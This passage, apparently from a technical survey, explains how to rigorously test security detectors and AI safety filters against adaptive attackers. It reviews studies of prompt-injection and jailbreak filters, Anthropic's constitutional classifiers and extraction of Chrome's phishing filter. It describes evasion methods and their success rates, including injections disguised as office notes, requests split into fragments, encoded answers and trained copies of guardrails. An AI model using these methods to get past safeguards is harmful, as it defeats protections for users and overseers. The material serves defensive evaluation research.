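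Attacks on diffusion purification have also improved. This defence uses an image-generating model to clean each picture before the classifier labels it. *ADBM* (2024) reports that one such defence had a robust accuracy of 71.29% in its designers' evaluation, 51.13% under a later group's method, and 45.83% under the attack in *ADBM*. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that AutoAttack succeeded less often against these defences than an ordinary gradient search that averaged over their randomness.

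*TARO* (2026) reports that two standard purification defences had a robust accuracy of 0.0% against DiffBreak, a 2025 attack designed to defeat them. DiffBreak makes broad, smooth changes and does not keep to the usual distortion limit, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The newer defence proposed in *TARO* held up much better, but people had had little time to try to break it.

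Adaptive attacks designed for older defenses can also work poorly against newer ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why this happens when the 2018 trick of pretending that a cleaning step leaves the image unchanged is used on diffusion purifiers. Simple filters leave most of an image alone, but a diffusion purifier noticeably changes even a clean one. A designer who tested a purifier with only the old trick would overestimate its robustness.

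AI agents can now do some of the tailoring that Tramèr and colleagues thought only people could do. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues gave language models the code of published defences and asked them to write attacks. An attack succeeded if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half. A group of agents working together broke 87% of the defences from a teaching course but only 37% of those in researchers' own, messier code. Claude Opus 4, the best single model on the researchers' code, broke 30%. Those models are now well over a year old, so current ones would probably do better. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised algorithms that beat more than 30 existing methods of attacking language models.

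Even so, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the original problem, robustness to small changes in images, remains largely unsolved after a decade, and that many tests of new defences still lack rigour.

### Setting the terms of the test

A hand-weighted detector is much simpler than these classifiers, but the same mistakes can spoil a test of it. The tester should first write down what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change and how many inputs the attacker may submit. Athalye and colleagues recommend making claims specific enough for someone else to disprove. For example, a tester might claim that, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, an attacker who has the rules and weights and can send 1,000 requests gets a working SQL injection past the firewall at most 5% of the time.

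The operator has to finish the detector before the tester designs an adaptive attack, and keep it unchanged during the test. If the operator changes a weight after seeing the results, the tester has to redesign the attack for the new version. Otherwise the test shows only that the new version stops the old attack.

Testers also have to fix the false alarm rate in advance, on harmless inputs like those the detector will face. Otherwise, a detector can pass the test by blocking everything. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting the detection rate at 1% false alarms so that readers can compare detectors, though a busy website would need a much lower rate. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) reports that an untrained version of its safeguard for AI agents rejected almost everything, so the original attack never succeeded and the agent completed none of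 its harmless tasks. Attacks adapted to the safeguard still succeeded between 12.5% and 37.5% of the time.

### Attacking the score

The tester should use the detector's score to guide the attack, even if real attackers would see only "blocked" or "passed". If the detector withstands a thorough search guided by the score, it should also withstand attackers who have less information.

Carlini and Wagner's objective carries over with little change. For the toy detector, the tester could minimise

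removal cost + c × max(score − 6, 0)

since 6 is the highest score that passes. With c set to 3, leaving the attack alone gives 24, removing B and C gives 5, and removing B, C and D gives 4, which is the minimum and the cheapest real evasion.

A tester can easily get this objective slightly wrong. If the tester subtracted 7 instead of 6, removing B and C would give a total of 2 and look like the best possible attack, but the detector would still block the resulting score of 7. Even a perfect search would then fail, and the tester might attribute the failure to the detector's strength. Tramèr and colleagues found that many published tests had this kind of fault, in which the best solution to the attacker's objective was not a successful attack.

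On a real firewall, the tester needs a program that edits the request itself, such as WAF-A-MoLE. The tester then has to run each disguised attack against a test copy of the target and count only those that still work. If 60 of 100 disguised injections pass the firewall but only 15 still extract data, the attack success rate is 15%. Reporting 60% would overstate the rate by a factor of four.

A tester can run a SQL injection against a database to see whether it works, but it is harder to judge whether a language model's answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues note that automated judges often count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that used the same judge as its own filter would get a perfect score, because it would block every answer the judge counts as a success.

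### Checking that the attack is strong enough

No single attack method finds every way past a detector. Suppose one method gets requests 1 to 4 out of ten past a firewall, and another gets requests 4 to 7 past. Each method has a 40% success rate, so their average is also 40%, but an attacker who can try both gets seven requests through. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each input by the attack that works best on it.

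Testing should also include human attackers. Simple programs do better than any human against image classifiers, but Nasr and colleagues, who tested twelve defences for language models, say that experts still routinely succeed there where automated attacks have failed. Web firewalls are probably somewhere in between. A program can make thousands of small edits, but one winner of the 2011 contest got through by using a cookie, which no rule inspected.

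A few checks can show that an attack is too weak to prove anything. Most of them follow from the principle that extra effort or knowledge should never lower the success rate. Athalye and colleagues give a list for image classifiers, and most of it applies to a hand-weighted detector:

- An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't.
- A search that takes many steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single step.
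- Random edits should not find an evasion that the directed search missed.
- Allowing more changes to the input should raise the success rate.

They add that an attack with no limit on distortion should always succeed. If the attacker may remove every signal that a hand-weighted detector counts, the score falls to zero and anything gets through, so a failed attack means that the testing program is faulty. But if the attack must keep working, and the signals it can't do without are enough to reach the threshold, the detector can stop it every time.

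Running the adapted attacks against an unprotected system shows whether adapting them made them weaker. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) reworded attacks on AI agents to get around its defence, and none succeeded. However, the reworded attacks also did worse than the originals against the undefended agent, so their failure is weak evidence that the defence works. The paper also used two automatic search methods that made the attacks stronger. The success rate against the defence stayed very low, which is better evidence.

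Finally, the tester should report the attack's success rate at several query counts, such as 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. If the rate is still rising at the largest count, the search had not finished and the true rate is higher. If the rate levelled off long before then, this attack method has probably found what it can. An operator who can limit each visitor to 50 requests an hour can use these results to see how much that limit would help. These tests cover a single detector; a stack of detectors needs further controls to show what each layer contributes.

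### What zero successes proves

Sometimes every attack in a test fails. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Attempts, all failed | Success rate not ruled out, up to |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
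| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

An attacker whose attempts each have a 0.3% chance of success has a 95% chance of getting through at least once in a thousand tries. In general, even if every one of n test attempts fails, an attacker who makes n attempts of the same kind could still be likely to get through at least once.

The attempts also have to be independent, and in security tests they seldom are. If a tester makes 100 attempts by changing the spacing in five basic attacks, and the detector ignores spacing, the tester has made only five independent attempts, and the limit is 45% instead of 3%. A hand-weighted detector always gives the same result for the same input, so resubmitting an attack adds no information.

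More importantly, the formula covers only attacks like those in the test. A tester could remove one signal at a time from the toy attack and from a thousand similar attacks, and never get past the detector. The formula would then put the success rate below 0.3%, but an attacker who knew the weights would remove B, C and D and get through on the first try.

### How much computing to allow the attacker

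Researchers disagree about whether a test should limit the attacker's computing power. Athalye and colleagues think such limits are meaningless. They argue that taking ten seconds to break instead of one does not make a defence more robust. In their view, a test should measure the strength of the defence itself, which does not change when computers get faster or someone writes a better program.

Designers have also misjudged which attacks are computationally feasible. Athalye and colleagues studied a defence that randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had considered an attack that averaged over many of the random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried it out, and accuracy on the attacked images fell from 32.8% to zero.

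The opposing argument is that an operator wants to know whether anyone will bother to attack, as in Dalvi and colleagues' game. If breaking a filter cost $500 in computing and earned $100, a test with unlimited computing would report a failure that no profit-seeking attacker would cause. Real attackers may also have easier options. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that critics of research on adversarial images have reasonably asked "so what?", since a physical sticker often fools a classifier as well as an invisible change does.

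Zhang and colleagues show how quickly that judgement can go out of date. They altered images using publicly available models and a technique from 2016, and sent them to commercial systems that answer questions about pictures. In hundreds of attempts to disguise a person's identity or get sexual content past a filter, the success rate across six systems ranged from 22% to 100%. Although the attack had improved little, it had become more useful to attackers because people now rely on these systems to check facts and moderate content.

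Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers should say whether they are studying a real-world weakness or trying to understand the problem scientifically. That would settle some of the argument over limits on computing, since a limit makes sense for the first purpose but hinders the second. *AutoAdvExBench* sensibly sets no limit but asks researchers to report how much computing they used. In the benchmark's first version (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent's attempt to break a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, so a defence that is safe only because attacking it takes an expert's time may not stay safe for long.

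Testers should count an attacker's computation and queries separately. Attackers run computations on their own machines, where the operator can't see or limit them, but every query goes through the operator's system.

When a hand-weighted detector's weights are public, an attacker needs very little computation to choose which rules to avoid. Even if an attack matched all 62 of the SQL injection rules that Floris and colleagues used, the table for finding the easiest set of rules to avoid would have fewer than 20,000 entries, which a laptop can fill in almost instantly. Most of the attacker's effort goes into rewriting the injection so that it avoids those rules and still works, and a test should measure that effort in hours of skilled work and in queries.

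## Filters against jailbreaks and prompt injection under adaptive attack

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, the attacker is instead a third party who plants instructions in something the model will read while it works for somebody else. For example, if a person asks an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email, to summarise their calendar, one of the invitations might contain hidden instructions to forward private messages to a stranger.

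A filter against prompt injection has to detect whether an instruction came from the wrong person, and the words alone often don't show that. For example, "forward this message" is an ordinary request when it comes from the user, whereas instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them.

### Kinds of filter

Developers filter a model's inputs, its outputs, or both. The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words and patterns, much like a firewall's rules. Word lists flag harmless requests because they mention a dangerous topic, and larger filters can make the same mistake. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, found that trained filters sometimes flagged a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved.

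Another kind measures how likely the text is. A language model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability, given the tokens before it. If these probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

and the filter blocks any text whose perplexity is above a threshold. If every token had a 1 in 20 chance, the perplexity would be 20. Random characters might have a 1 in 5,000 chance each, for a perplexity of 5,000. Because the measure is an average, ordinary text dilutes it. Twenty such random tokens among 200 ordinary ones bring the perplexity of the whole passage to only 33.

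Trained classifiers estimate the probability that a text is an attack. Many are small language models fine-tuned on examples of attacks and harmless text. Some developers instead ask a general-purpose model whether a text contains an attack.

A scoring scheme combines several of these with set weights. In the toy detector, signal A could be an alarm from a trained classifier, B a phrase telling the model to disregard its instructions, C encoded text and D high perplexity. An attacker who rewrote the request in plain, polite English would remove B, C and D. Even if the classifier still flagged the attack, the score would be 5 and the attack would pass.

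None of the filters with published designs in the adaptive tests below adds up hand-set points in this way. The perplexity filter comes close, with one signal and a fixed threshold, as does a system Anthropic described in 2026, which adds two learned signals with fixed weights. The rest of the evidence is indirect. It shows how well an attacker can search against a filter's score, which works the same way whether people or an algorithm set the weights, but it doesn't show how many attempts a hand-weighted prompt filter would withstand.

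### Twelve defences and four families of attack

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They used four families of attack, all of which repeat the same loop: propose inputs, score the results, and use the most promising inputs to propose more. The families differ mainly in who or what proposes the inputs.

Gradient attacks calculate which token change would most help the attack. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes the attacks and the researchers update its weights to favour those that scored well. In the search attack, one language model rewrites earlier attempts, eight versions at a time, and a second rates each result from 1 to 10. The fourth family is attacks by humans.

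Eight of the twelve defences were not filters. The table gives the highest success rate the automated attacks reached against each. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's own test procedure where they could, so the rates shouldn't be read as a ranking of the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | 99% |
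| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 100% |
| RPO | Adds a safety instruction optimised against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Every case |
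| MELON | Reruns the agent with a different task and compares its actions | 95% |

MELON relies partly on the attacker not knowing what the second task is. With the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without using any information about the defence. When the researchers supplied MELON's paper and code, the search produced instructions that applied only during the real task, and the success rate rose to 95%.

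### The four filters

Nasr and colleagues tested four filters: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small trained classifiers, while Google has not published Model Armor's design. They put each filter in front of an agent that handled simulated email, travel bookings and workplace chat, then ran the search attack with up to 800 queries per scenario. The attacker saw each filter's confidence score as well as its decision.

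Every column of the table except the last is for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The median query counts exclude scenarios where the attack never succeeded.

| Filter | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed | Adaptive success, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
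| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |

PIGuard, the strongest filter, stopped every static attack, but adapted attacks succeeded 71% of the time, and it cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by about half. Protect AI's detector disrupted the agent just as much and stopped fewer attacks. It also mistook some confidential data for attacks and blocked it. The researchers left those scenarios out of its results, which may be why attacks on GPT-5 Mini seem to succeed more often with this filter than with none.

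PromptGuard barely disrupted the agent's work but stopped almost no attacks. Model Armor stopped few static attacks, and the agent completed about a fifth fewer tasks with it. With GPT-5 Mini, however, Model Armor lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 56%.

Static attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a filter. Any filter, even one that did nothing, would therefore have had a perfect result when tested on that model with static attacks.

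The filters did raise the median number of queries the attacker needed, from 13 to between 21 and 46. That helps somewhat if the operator notices repeated attempts and cuts them off. It gives little protection if the attacker can practice on another copy of the same filter, and three of these four are free to download.

Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes and presented the attacker's request as a step in some company procedure. Nasr and colleagues argue that a filter could catch such text only by also blocking much more of the harmless text. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

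### What the human attackers added

More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. Only some of the 40 challenges had a defence in place, and contestants weren't told which. They could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt, and each challenge was beaten by at least one person.

People and the search attack both faced 29 of the scenarios. The participants together succeeded in all 29, and the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Among individuals who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and two others did worse than the search.

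In the contest, attempts succeeded more often with PromptGuard in place than without it on five of the six models, for example 23.8% against 9.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is strange, because a filter that can only block text should not make an injection easier. Prizes went to the shortest successful text, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting shorter versions, which probably inflated some of the rates. The success rate is therefore a poor measure of these defences, and the fact that every challenge was beaten at least once is more informative.

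### Attacks with full access

An attacker who has the filter's parameters can calculate how to change the text instead of searching by trial and error. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences against an attacker with this kind of access. Three were detectors. The others warned the model about injections, put markers around untrusted text, repeated the user's request, paraphrased the untrusted text or trained the model on failed attacks.

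The attacker added a string of tokens to each injection. Against the two detectors that used a classifier or a language model, it chose the string to minimise

α × L_attack + (1 − α) × L_detect

L_attack falls as the agent becomes more likely to take the attacker's action, and L_detect falls as the detector becomes more likely to call the text harmless. The constant α sets the relative weight of the two terms. Carlini and Wagner's attack on image detectors had the same form but changed pixels instead of tokens.

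The next table shows how many injections each detector caught on an agent running on Vicuna-7B, a small open model.

| Detector | Original injections caught | Adapted injections caught |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier from Protect AI | 61% | 1% |
| Language model asked for a yes or no | 34% | 0% |
| Perplexity threshold | 0% | 1% |

The perplexity filter missed all the original injections because they were normal English and the researchers had set the threshold just high enough to let them through. It was meant to catch the gibberish that gradient attacks usually produce, and it caught 65% of injections containing strings from an ordinary gradient attack. Zhan and colleagues then switched to a method that builds the string from left to right and prefers readable text, and detection fell to 1%. The gibberish was a by-product of one search method, like the altered border pixels that made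 adversarial digits detectable.

Every adapted attack succeeded more than half the time against every defence on both agents tested, but these success rates reflect weak agents as well as weak defences. Without any defence, the original injections succeeded 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent but only 9% on the Llama 3 8B agent. The added strings hid the attack and also made both agents more likely to follow the injected instructions, so the fall in detection rates is a better measure of how the filters performed. The models were also small, and Zhan and colleagues did not measure false alarms or test several defences together.

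### Learning from one attempt to the next

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested whether an attacker who makes many attempts succeeds by learning from failures or by luck. An attacking model had 15 attempts at each of 36 contests. It won 13 contests when it could see its earlier attempts and the responses to them, and none when it could not.

The defenders in this benchmark were language models with no separate filter, and they had to protect a secret or make a sound decision. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked and defended in 21 scenarios, such as one where a paper's author tries to get a reviewing model to accept forged scores. After one round, attackers had beaten Gemini in 1% of contests and the other two models in none. After 15 rounds, they had beaten Claude in 7.9%, GPT-5.4 in 9.5% and Gemini in 16.8%, and these rates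 were still rising.

A fixed instruction gave uneven protection. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to trust the original task over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, this cut the attacker's success rate from 41% to 26%. It stopped every attack in two scenarios where the attacker relied on false authority, including the one with forged scores, but made no difference in one where the defender had to keep a password secret.

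When the researchers replayed successful attack sequences, 67% worked again on the same model and 12% worked on a different one. Some replays failed because a model's answers are partly random. A hand-weighted filter is not random, so a text that passes once will keep passing on every site that runs the same version.

In three scenarios, attackers also succeeded more often when the defender had no record of earlier attempts (57%) than when it could see the previous rounds (31%). A filter that scores each input separately keeps no record of failed attempts, although an operator can keep one outside the filter.

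### Evidence that filters work

Xin and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They noted that researchers usually test jailbreaks on a model without filters, while companies often add them. They disguised 417 harmful requests with ten published jailbreak methods and tested them against six filters, all of which checked inputs and five of which also checked outputs. For almost every method, at least one filter caught nearly all the attacks.

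That finding is weaker than it sounds, because one of the filters, an early version of PromptGuard, caught nearly every jailbreak but also flagged all 417 harmless requests that the researchers wrote on similar topics. If a group includes a filter that blocks almost everything, at least one filter will catch almost any attack.

LlamaGuard, a classifier from Meta, is a fairer example. It caught 96% of the undisguised harmful requests and flagged 6% of the harmless ones. The table shows how well LlamaGuard and OpenAI's moderation filter did against five of the jailbreak methods on the open model Mistral 7B.

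| Jailbreak method | Success with no filter | Passed OpenAI's filter | Passed LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Adaptive" (random search on added text) | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| TAP (a model refines the request) | 98% | 28% | 8% |
| AutoDAN (breeds and mutates prompts) | 98% | 37% | 13% |
| DrAttack (splits the request up) | 67% | 29% | 26% |
| CodeChameleon (disguises it as a coding task) | 42% | 64% | 20% |

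The last two columns count every attack that passed, including those that would not have worked on the model. The methods that hid the request best were worse at getting a useful answer, another example of the working-attack constraint.

The researchers ran each attack as published, and these attacks were designed to overcome a model's own refusals, not to evade the filters. Even the one called "Adaptive" adapts only to the model. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, which introduced it, describes a search for added text that makes the model likely to begin its reply with a word like "Sure". The search does not favor text that looks harmless, so it is unsurprising that both filters caught everything the attack produced.

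Xin and colleagues measured what Carlini and Wagner called a zero-knowledge attack, and their results are useful for judging that kind of attack. Plenty of people who try to jailbreak a chatbot copy a method from the internet, and a filter like LlamaGuard would stop most of them. Jailbreak papers that test unfiltered models also report higher success rates than the same attacks would achieve against a filtered product. But the study doesn't contradict Nasr and colleagues, whose attackers adjusted their text until the filter let it through.

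### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a trained filter can withstand people trying to beat it. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution, and a language model used it to generate thousands of harmless and harmful requests and answers. They then translated and paraphrased these, disguised some with known jailbreaks, and had a model invent new attacks. They trained one classifier on the inputs and another on the outputs. The output classifier re-estimates the danger after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

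Sharma and colleagues ran a bounty programme that invited 405 people to attack a version that guarded against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part. They knew how the system was designed and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. The researchers estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours attacking the system, with a likely range of 3,242 to 7,417.

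None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nine reports answered more than six questions to that standard. Many of the better results came from exploiting the automatic grader, for instance with very long answers that happened to mention the right topics. One participant found a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier triggered, which at first looked like a universal jailbreak.

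However, this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a product. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version aimed at chemical weapons content, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. It blocked 95% of a large set of automated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. No human attackers had tested it, because the 4,720 hours of human testing were on the earlier version.

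### The later versions

People eventually found ways through. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in a system with separate input and output classifiers. Attackers could scatter a request in harmless-looking pieces and have the model reassemble it, or have the model answer in a code that looked innocent to the output classifier, which hadn't seen the question. Two such disguises also made the model's answers worse, cutting its accuracy on a hard science test from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other.

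Anthropic responded with an "exchange" classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the question. The next version added a first classifier that uses little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better one. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers that the guarded model computes internally as it generates text. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe would add up about 188,000 numbers for each token.

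Paid testers attacked all four systems. The table shows the number of high-risk bypasses, meaning attack methods that got a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
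| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found one bypass. It took 30 hours to find and did not work on all eight questions. Four of the thirteen bypasses of the first system worked on all eight, as did one of the two bypasses of the exchange classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues call the final system the most robust of the four, but a single bypass is too little data to establish that. If the final system were as easy to bypass as the two-stage system, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 bypasses on average, with a 48% chance of one or none. Even at the first system's rate, the chance of one or none would be about 12%. The evidence is stronger that the final system is at least not much worse, while refusing very little and needing about a thirtieth of the first system's computing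 power.

Bounty results also miss some bypasses. No participant found a method that worked on all eight questions against the two-stage system, but expert testers outside the programme found one, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Why some filters lasted longer

The final version's score for a suspicious exchange is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Like the toy detector, this is a weighted sum with fixed weights and a threshold. When the researchers tried other weights for a similar pair, equal weighting was close to the best, as Dawes would have predicted. They say combining the probe and the classifier helps because the two rank attacks differently. Fixed weights alone evidently don't make a filter fail, and the quality of the two signals matters far more than whether a weight is 0.55 or 0.5.

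An attacker has to give up more to remove these signals than to remove those a word list relies on. Someone who wants weapon-making instructions needs the model to produce them in a usable form, and a classifier that reads the question and answer together looks for those instructions. The attacker can disguise them, but heavy disguise makes the answer worse. Suspicious phrases, gibberish and encoded text are only by-products of particular ways of asking, so an attacker can avoid them by asking differently. The probe may be harder still to fool, since the attacker can influence the model's internal numbers only indirectly. However, the evidence for the probe on its own comes from a static test on about 7,000 recorded jailbreaks.

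Injection filters have no such signal, because the action an attacker wants, such as sending an email, is often one that users request every day. Some defences avoid the problem by having the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so that planted instructions cannot change the plan. Nasr and colleagues did not test these defences because most of the attacks were certain to fail against them. Such defences suit only tasks that the agent can plan in advance.

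Anthropic also revised its filter after each round of attacks, whereas the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested did not change during the search. The classifiers' training data covered many disguised versions of the same content, more than an analyst could cover by writing patterns by hand.

The test conditions also differed, always in favour of Anthropic's classifiers. The bounty participants saw only whether the system blocked them and, in the first programme, which of their submitted answers had passed. The search attack read each filter's confidence score, and Zhan and colleagues' attacker had the parameters. The bounty programmes also defined success much more strictly. Nasr and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent took one forbidden action, while a universal jailbreak had to work on nearly every question. In the first bounty programme, more than 30 reports obtained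 at least a half-detailed answer to the easiest question, and these would count as successful attacks if each question were scored separately.

An attacker with score feedback might therefore get through Anthropic's classifiers much faster than the bounty participants did. To find out how much of the classifiers' resistance comes from better signals and how much from giving the attacker less information, researchers would have to attack both the classifiers and a hand-weighted filter with the same access, number of queries and definition of success.

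## Whether secrecy, randomness and retuning help

Anthropic's bounty participants saw little more than whether the system had blocked them, and the company revised its filter between rounds. The owner of a hand-weighted detector can similarly hide the weights and scores, vary them at random, change them regularly, or limit how often anyone can try. None of these measures changes the signals, so none would have stopped Wagner and Soto's sequence of system calls, which scored zero whatever the weights.

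### What hiding the score gains

Hiding the total score stops an attacker from working out the weights from a few submissions, and it adds no false alarms. In Lowd and Meek's tests with their longest word list, an attacker who saw only "blocked" or "passed" needed five to eleven times as many submissions as one who saw the score would have needed.

Hiding the reasons for a block hurts honest users most. A customer whose message the filter blocked can't tell which phrase to change, and a mail administrator who can't see the matched rules can't find the faulty one. An operator can keep the reasons in an internal log, but support staff then have to answer questions from users who no longer see the reason in the error message.

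Kerckhoffs's principle allows an owner to hide the weights, but not to depend on their staying hidden. Google's phishing filter is a good example of why. It ran inside the Chrome browser, on users' own computers, and scored each page for signs that it was a fake built to collect passwords. It had 2,130 rules with learned weights, and all but the first combined one to four signals. The filter added up the weights of the matching rules, scaled by the strength of their signals, to get a total L, and then computed

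score = e^L / (1 + e^L)

It treated a page as suspicious if the score was at least 0.5, which is the same as L ≥ 0, so it was in effect a weighted sum with a threshold of zero.

Google had tried to hide the signals by storing each one as a hash, a scrambled value that nobody can reverse directly. But anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. Liang, Su and colleagues (*Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, 2016) read the weights from the memory of a running browser, then hashed domain names, old phishing addresses, text in seven languages and short combinations of letters. They recovered 815 of the 1,009 signals, which gave them 1,807 complete rules (84.8%) and parts of another 196.

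They then tested 100 real phishing pages and got all of them past the filter. Adding reassuring signals of a single kind was enough for every page, and took 2.2 additions on average and six at most. Removing suspicious signals also worked on every page, and took at most five removals. One fake bank page's score fell from 0.9986 to 0.2784 after six additions, so L fell from about 6.6 to −1.0.

The low score also let the attacker avoid a second filter, which ran on Google's servers and which attackers couldn't study. Unless a page was already on a blacklist, Chrome sent its address to those servers for a closer check only if the local filter, which attackers could study, rated the page suspicious.

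Liang and colleagues considered closing the source code and scrambling the program's logic, and concluded that both would only slow an attacker who controls the computer the filter runs on. Frequent updates would not have helped much either, since the attacker would receive the new weights too. Google later added a classifier that uses an image of the page. Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023) report in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* that they bypassed it completely with pages that still looked right to a visitor.

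### Copying a filter from its answers

Keeping the filter on a server prevents this kind of extraction, but an attacker can still train a copy on the server's answers. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this to the safeguards of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*. They started from 3,600 jailbreak prompts or 4,200 injection prompts and trained a small open model to respond as the guarded system did. After each round, they generated new prompts similar to the ones on which the model and the guarded system had disagreed most. About 600 rounds cost less than $85 in fees. They don't report the total number of queries.

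Yao and colleagues report that the copies matched the originals' rules more than 92% of the time, but they measured this with multiple-choice questions about values and ethics, not by checking whether both blocked the same inputs. The copies were worse at filtering. On the jailbreak prompts, a separate moderation model gave ChatGPT's output an average toxicity score of 0.025 and the copy's 0.201. The scores were closer on the injection prompts, at 0.164 for ChatGPT and 0.219 for the copy. Yao and colleagues also did not test whether attacks that beat a copy also beat the original.

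An attack developed on one detector might not work on another. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes altered images that make safety filters raise false alarms. These worked 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on the filter they were made for, but at most 3.7% of the time on three others, which used different components to read images. But McFadden and colleagues' attacker nearly always succeeded after practising on a linear malware detector of the same design as the target. More queries don't always give an attacker a better copy of the target to practise on. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compared six ways of copying language models and found that larger query budgets did not uniformly improve the copies.

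Secrecy therefore protects an unusual filter better than a standard one. A site that runs public rules with a few private adjustments keeps little secret. Hiding a detail also doesn't help if the attack doesn't depend on it. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026), attackers who didn't know the question a guard model had to answer about each text still got past it every time.

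### Random weights

An owner can also make the weights unpredictable. Suppose a coin toss decides, for each input, whether the toy detector uses its usual weights or a second set in which A is worth 8 and B, C and D are worth 2 each. The threshold is still 7. The attacker knows both sets but not which one will be used.

| Signals left | Removal cost | Usual weights | Second set | Chance of passing |
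|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5, passes | 8, blocked | 50% |
| B, C, D | 4 | 9, blocked | 6, passes | 50% |
| B, D | 5 | 6, passes | 4, passes | 100% |

An attacker could get past either set alone by spending 4. Against the random detector, spending 4 works only half the time, and getting through every time takes 5. An attacker who gained 4.5 from getting through would have attacked either fixed detector but gives up on the random one. Anyone who gains more than 5 looks for the disguise that does best on average, which leaves B and D and always gets through. A harmless input that contains only A now fails half the time, and its sender can't discover why.

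In 2008, Biggio, Fumera and Roli tested randomisation on SpamAssassin in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*. They fitted 100 sets of weights for its 619 rules, each to a different random sample of 1,000 emails, and had the filter pick one set at random. The simulated spammer knew all 100 sets. It gained 5 for each message that got through and lost 1 for every point it took off a rule's score.

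| Spammer | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Does not adapt | 0.97% |
| Adapts, knows which set the filter drew | 19.55% |
| Adapts, knows only the 100 possible sets | 11.21% |

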